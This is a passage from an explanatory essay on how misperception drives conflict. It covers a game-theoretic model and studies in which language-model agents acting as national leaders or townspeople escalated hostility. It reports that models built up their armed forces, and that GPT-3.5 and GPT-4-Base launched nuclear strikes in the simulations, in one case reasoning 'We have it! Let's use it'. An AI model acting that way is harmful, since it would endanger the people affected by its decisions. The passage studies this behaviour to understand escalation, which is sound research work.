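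Suppose A acts peacefully but B mistakenly sees an attack. B thinks A is probably aggressive, so it attacks. The next member of A sees a real attack, doesn't know that A's own act prompted it, and attacks in turn. From then on, every act is hostile and each side perceives the other's acts correctly.

The fighting ends because a hostile act gradually becomes worse evidence of an aggressive character. Somebody who sees one on turn *t* knows that a single misperception on any earlier turn would have been enough to start the conflict. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the other group is truly aggressive as

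μₜ = μ₀ ÷ (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀) × (1 − (1 − π)ᵗ))

The last bracket is the probability that at least one peaceful act has looked hostile so far. In this example, μ₀ is 10% and π is 5%.

| Turn | Chance of at least one misperception so far | Probability that the other group is aggressive, after a hostile signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69% |
| 2 | 10% | 53% |
| 4 | 19% | 37% |
| 8 | 34% | 25% |

If peace is worth trying once this probability is 25% or lower, the member who acts on turn 8 makes a peaceful move even after seeing an attack. Cooperation then resumes unless the other group really is aggressive or misreads this move as well. The next member knows that a fresh start was due on turn 8, so the count begins again, and the groups alternate between peace and conflict indefinitely.

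Making misperceptions rarer has a limited benefit, because a hostile act then becomes stronger evidence of bad character. If π fell from 5% to 0.5% and the threshold stayed at 25%, the groups would wait until turn 81 to try again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that as π shrinks to zero, the share of time lost to conflict does too only if the groups' fear of each other, μ₀, also becomes negligible.

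An important assumption is that memory is short. If a group could discover that it had started the conflict, it would realise that the other side's attacks were no evidence of an aggressive character, and it would make peace at once. In a version where members remember several past signals, the groups still return to peace repeatedly, but at irregular intervals. In a later chapter, *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) conclude that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation and private ones to conflict.

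The other assumption is that peace is the best reply to peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that the groups would always fight if each encounter were a prisoner's dilemma instead. Misperceptions would be just as common, but they wouldn't change what the groups did.

The model therefore proves that misattribution can start a conflict between sensible groups, but not that it usually does. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention Northern Ireland, the Balkans and Colombia as places where long conflicts ended. These cases are consistent with the model but don't test it, since exhaustion or a change of leaders could also end a war. The basic model also has only one level of hostility, so a conflict can last longer but can't become more severe. An extension in the paper's appendix removes this limit.

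### Language models that escalate without an accident

Simulations can leave out accidents. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one language model play the leaders of eight countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every leader could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks and disarmament to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, all now long out of date, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and ran each starting situation ten times. In the neutral situation, no country had attacked another before the game began.

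Every model escalated at first, even in the neutral scenario. In every scenario the models built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed and disarming increased political stability in the simulation. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from an average of 10 points per country at the start of the neutral scenario to 26 at the end. It also took about one nuclear action per run, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none in any scenario. For most models the difference between start and finish was too small to be statistically reliable.

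The models escalated even though nobody had injected an accident, so accidents aren't necessary for escalation. But the models may still have misunderstood each other. If a country arms itself out of fear, for example, its neighbour may wrongly think it is preparing to attack, without any accident having occurred. The models also learned the results of each turn partly from another language model's summaries, which could have introduced errors. Rivera and colleagues recorded the models' private reasoning but did not measure what each model believed about the others' intentions.

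The models' published reasoning suggests several motives. As the leader of a country called Red, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a neighbour that had just acquired nuclear weapons, to remove the threat and dominate the region. The neighbour's weapons were real, so any mistake Red made was about how the neighbour would use them. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, explained one nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it", which is hard to describe as a misreading of anyone.

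The neutral start still contained sources of conflict, because Rivera and colleagues based the countries on real ones and gave them histories and goals. Some of the countries wanted to overturn the existing order, and a model that armed against one of them may have been following its instructions sensibly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study how the models behave without conflicting goals, the condition that would best reveal a tendency to escalate for its own sake.

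In a December 2025 simulation, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues instead gave the agents their suspicions directly (*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*). They divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two arbitrary groups and ran the simulation for three simulated days. The software repeatedly inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. Some agents read that they felt physically threatened by the other group (a realistic threat), some that they felt their traditions were threatened (a symbolic threat), some read both, and some neither.

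Both beliefs made agents more hostile, but realistic threat had the larger effect. In a statistical model of hostile acts per hour, its coefficient was 0.33, compared with 0.16 for symbolic threat. When agents believed in both threats, the symbolic one added almost no further hostility. Friendly or neutral contact with the other group was followed by fewer hostile acts in the next hour (−0.46), but the agents arranged these meetings themselves, so those who were already becoming friendlier may have been more willing to meet.

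This design changes what the agents believe without changing their actual situation, at least until they begin to attack each other. Very few studies of escalation do that. The results support the second half of the path from misattribution to conflict, since agents that believe in a threat act with more hostility. They provide no evidence about the first half, because the agents never had to interpret an ambiguous event. A sentence such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" may also serve as an instruction to play a role, which an agent could follow without inferring anything. The comparison group's statements explicitly denied any threat, so part of the difference may come from calming that group rather than alarming the other.

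Hostile acts peaked early and then declined, although the threatening statements continued throughout. The beliefs raised the level of hostility but did not make it grow over time. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral models because more heavily restrained ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, suppress hostility, so these effects may differ in size in the systems most people use.

### How to tell four causes apart

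An agent may respond harshly because it mistakes an accident for an attack, because it correctly recognises an attack, because it needs to punish in order to deter, or because it is disposed to escalate whatever happens. A single harsh move looks the same in all four cases, but they differ in what change in circumstances would stop the agent from responding harshly.

The simplest change is to give the agent private, convincing proof of what caused the disturbance. An agent that mistook an accident for an attack should then stop escalating. A firm in Green and Porter's cartel would continue, because it already knew that nobody had cheated and its rival would still be selling the larger quantity. The proof has to be private because, if both firms could always verify that demand was weak, they could agree to ignore the low prices it caused.

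A second change is to make everyone's actions public from then on, while leaving accidents as common as before. The cartel could then start price wars only over proven cheating, so the price wars that follow weak demand should end. An agent defending itself against a real attacker should keep fighting for as long as the attacks continue. If a visibly peaceful opponent replaces the attacker, that agent should stop too, and only an agent disposed to escalate would continue.

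| Cause of the harsh response | After private proof of what happened | After everybody's actions become public | After a visibly peaceful opponent takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief in an attack | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Punishment needed to deter | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Correct belief in an attack | Continues | Continues while the attacks do | Stops |
| Disposition to escalate | Continues | Continues | Continues |

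The difference between the first two tests matters for interpreting the best human experiment, in which Rand and colleagues found that people defected much less when they could see what their partners had intended. Both partners could see intentions, which removed mistakes about intent but also the need to punish accidents as a deterrent. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing one player the other's intended moves without telling the other. If the informed player still punished accidents, mistaken belief would not be the reason.

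The causes also mix within a single conflict, so the tests have to apply to each move separately. In the feuds between agents that Mahadew and Shock describe, for example, proof of what had happened would have stopped the first retaliation, which followed a false alarm, but not the replies, which were based on correct beliefs.
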